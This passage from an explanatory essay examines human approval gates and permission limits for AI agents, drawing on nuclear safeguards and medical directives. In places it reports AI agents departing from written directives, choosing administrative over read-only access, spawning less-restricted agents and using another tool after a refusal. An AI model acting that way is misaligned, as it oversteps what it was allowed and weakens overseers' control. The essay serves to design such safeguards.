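The formula treats p as fixed, but an attacker who finds a weakness can send the same harmful request a thousand times. A gate can also deter attempts. Some thieves won't try a large transfer if they know that a person will call the customer first. But an engineer who expects somebody else to check may give the agent looser limits.

A record of who approved what can also be worth the effort, even if the approver rarely catches anything. It helps a company find out how a mistake happened and an injured customer find someone to hold responsible.

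Averages work best when the company itself bears the losses and can absorb them. Suppose a company worth $10 million runs an agent that has a 1 in 100 million chance, on each request, of leaking records and costing other people $1 billion. The company can't lose more than it's worth, so a perfect gate saves it an average of 10 cents per request. If the gate costs $1 per request, it fails the company's test, but it would be well worth having because it saves everyone else an average of $10 per request.

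Some losses are too large to weigh against the price of preventing them. The US Department of Defense sets a maximum probability for an accidental nuclear explosion and requires engineers to stay below it, rather than comparing the price of a stronglink with the average cost of an explosion. For the few agent actions that could kill people or destroy a company, a similar limit makes more sense than a price.

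### Can the work wait?

Zhou told Vorwerck about an agent he started at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning. If it had needed approval at 10:30, it might have waited all night. Defenders of automatic checking see such delays as the main drawback of human approval, much more than the seconds it takes to click.

But the overnight run also shows how to avoid most of that delay. The agent did the reversible work while Zhou slept and left the finished proposals for him to judge. A company can often arrange a job so that the risky step comes last, or let the agent do other work while it waits for approval. Delay is hardest to avoid when an irreversible step comes in the middle and everything after it depends on the result.

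Sometimes even a minute is too long to wait for a person's authorization. Devitt gives the example of software that responds to a cyberattack faster than a person could understand it. A company using such software has to authorize its responses in advance or do without them, but it could still require a person to approve the drastic ones. It is much easier to let the software disconnect an infected computer from the network for an hour than to let it erase that computer.

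### Can anyone name the dangerous actions beforehand?

Medical directives show how difficult it can be to set limits in advance. Patients have used them since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding near the end of life. Devitt, citing a 2020 review by Morrison, reports that they have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but that much evidence shows no link between directives and the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and even a long conversation can't cover every combination of illness, treatment and prognosis.

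Devitt thinks machines may be easier to direct because people can restrict them to a few functions. She assumes that an autonomous system cannot depart from the authorized actions. A language model given an advance directive as text could depart from it, as agents often did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. An AI agent's directive therefore needs software to enforce it, as Nadella argues.

Software that enforces an agent's limits has to check facts that the people who wrote the limits didn't know. Anthropic notes that sending code to a repository can be routine if the repository is private but a leak if it's public, so auto mode now checks the destination first. It also checks for unsaved changes before a command that could discard them. A rule can cover cases like these only if someone has thought of them beforehand.

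OpenAI relies more on the model itself in cases nobody foresaw. Its Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). But in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI also wants models to use good judgment where instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

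Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If the objection is right, the guidance helps least in the situations that written limits also don't cover.

A simpler protection against unforeseen actions is to list what the agent may do instead of what it may not. Forgetting to permit a useful action usually does much less harm than forgetting to prohibit a dangerous one, because the agent has to stop and ask instead of going ahead. However, a coding agent that can run only listed commands may have to ask very often. A company could use a list of permissions for payments, live databases and messages to customers, and a more flexible checker for everything else.

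### Who answers for the result?

Nadella argues that a company can't outsource responsibility for what a model does on its behalf, whatever assurances the model's developer gives. Kunsman takes the same view of his own work. But it's unclear what this responsibility means when a person didn't see an action, or saw it only as one of 200 prompts.

Devitt lists three conditions for holding a commander morally responsible. The commander must be free to decide, know the circumstances and be able to act on the decision. Someone who takes the blame without meeting these conditions is in what Devitt, following Elish, calls a "moral crumple zone". They absorb the blame for a failure in the larger system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A junior employee who has to approve every action of an agent they don't understand could easily end up in this position, and their approval would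 not be much of a safeguard.

Advance directives can have the same weakness. Devitt writes that in medicine they carry more legal weight when the patient was well informed and had sustained conversations with experts. A single conversation counts for less, and misleading information can make a directive invalid. By that standard, "Don't ask again" is a poor directive, because the user selects it in a second, in the middle of another task, and may never see it again.

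Separating the two kinds of authority makes it easier to assign responsibility. Whoever sets P(m), the set of permitted actions, is responsible for having permitted them. If the agent does something outside P(m), the people who built and maintain the gate have to explain how the action got through. Responsibility is much less clear with a classifier that interprets what the user probably meant, because the user and the company that trained the classifier can each blame the other.

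Neely (2026), a business adviser, points out in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that banks already have different people decide how capable an employee is and how much authority to delegate to them. An analyst doesn't get signing rights over the treasury account just for being brilliant. The bank also keeps a register of who holds which powers. Neely thinks most companies that deploy AI settle both questions "with a single click".

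### Which actions count as higher-consequence?

To reserve human authorization for important actions, a company has to say which those are. Four criteria are in common use or follow from the failures described earlier, and each misses some serious cases:

| Criterion | An action it picks out | An action it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility: can anyone undo it? | Deleting the only copy of a database | Showing wrong prices that customers act on before anyone corrects them |
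| Reach: how much does it affect? | Changing a setting for every customer | Sending one patient's records to one stranger |
| Third parties: does it affect people who didn't ask for it? | Canceling a stranger's gym booking | Erasing the user's own unfinished book |
| Accumulation: what does it add up to? | The thirtieth $90 payment to one account | A single ruinous payment |

Anthropic combined reversibility and reach into one score when it graded the harm in real sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A single score makes sessions easy to compare, but it can hide cases where an action rates high on one criterion and low on the other. Adobe, for instance, uses agents in auto mode to build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and its engineers review the finished changes.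 A wrong price is easy to correct but could reach many people first.

Whether an act is reversible also depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file does much more harm if there is no recent backup. A company can therefore make some actions less consequential instead of guarding them more closely. For example, keeping deleted records for 30 days costs little and makes deletion reversible during that time, without requiring anyone to read an approval prompt.

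Effects on third parties need separate attention because the user may have no right to approve them. Magnussen's rule about messages works because they go out in his name and he can decide whether to send them. For the stranger's gym booking, authorization had to come from the stranger or the gym.

Powers can accumulate, as money can. When Claude chose the administrative role instead of read-only access, granting the role would have damaged nothing by itself, and an administrator could have revoked it. But it would have enlarged P(m) to include nearly everything in the account. An agent can also gain power by creating other agents with fewer restrictions, which Microsoft's draft forbids. Any action that expands what an agent can do later should therefore count as higher-consequence, even if it looks harmless.

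A company could require authorization whenever an action meets any of the four criteria, but this may produce so many requests that people approve them out of habit. If each criterion applied to 2% of an agent's actions, with no overlap, a day of 500 actions would produce 40 requests. At 33 seconds each, reading them would take 22 minutes, which one person could probably manage for one agent but not for ten.

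A workable setup for a refund agent might have two modes. In the ordinary mode, the agent may refund up to $100 to the customer's original card, with a daily total of $2,000. For anything else, a manager must open a higher mode, which covers one customer up to a set amount and closes after half an hour. The payment system, not the agent, enforces the limits of both modes. For a very large refund, the manager could approve the exact payment instead, since the time saved by opening a mode would be small compared with the possible loss.

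### Where the weapons comparison breaks down

Engineers can put a lock on a nuclear weapon's one dangerous function, but an AI agent has many small powers that become dangerous in combination or in particular circumstances. Reading a file and sending an email are both ordinary actions, for example, but together they can leak a secret. There may be no single place to put a lock that would stop every serious harm without blocking useful work. The comparison with nuclear weapons works best where an agent's power passes through one point, such as a bank's payment system or the password to a live database.

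Weapons and coding agents also differ in who controls authorization. An American custodian who guarded a bomb on an allied airbase had a different commander from the pilot who would drop it. The person who approves a coding agent's actions is usually the person who wants the job finished, and they can get the result sooner by approving an action, changing the mode or turning off the checks. When users approve their own agents' actions, the authority is separate from the agent but still held by someone who wants the job done.

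In a company, a colleague can authorize an agent to enter a mode that allows higher-consequence actions. Someone using a shopping agent at home has no such colleague, so a bank or shop may have to take that role. A bank already does this when it asks a customer to confirm an unusual payment on their phone.

Military authorization procedures also govern rare events. A crew may train for years and never receive a real launch order, so a real one gets everyone's attention. An AI agent can ask for permission hundreds of times a day, and the dangerous request may look like all the others. Under a two-person rule, the second approver would be as tired as the first unless requests became rare.

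Refusing to act without permission also does less harm for most AI agents than for a weapon. A Patriot battery that waits for permission may let a missile through, while a coding agent that waits until morning delays its user's work by a night. Software companies can therefore be much stricter than military commanders about forbidding action without permission, at least until agents run hospitals, power grids or defenses against other agents.

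An agent is harder to control than a weapon in one respect, because an agent whose request is refused may try a different tool, and some have found one that worked. A bomb can't work around its own locked arming circuit. A human crew could try, but its members know that they could go to prison. No such penalty deters an agent, so a safeguard that is good enough for a missile crew may not be good enough for software.
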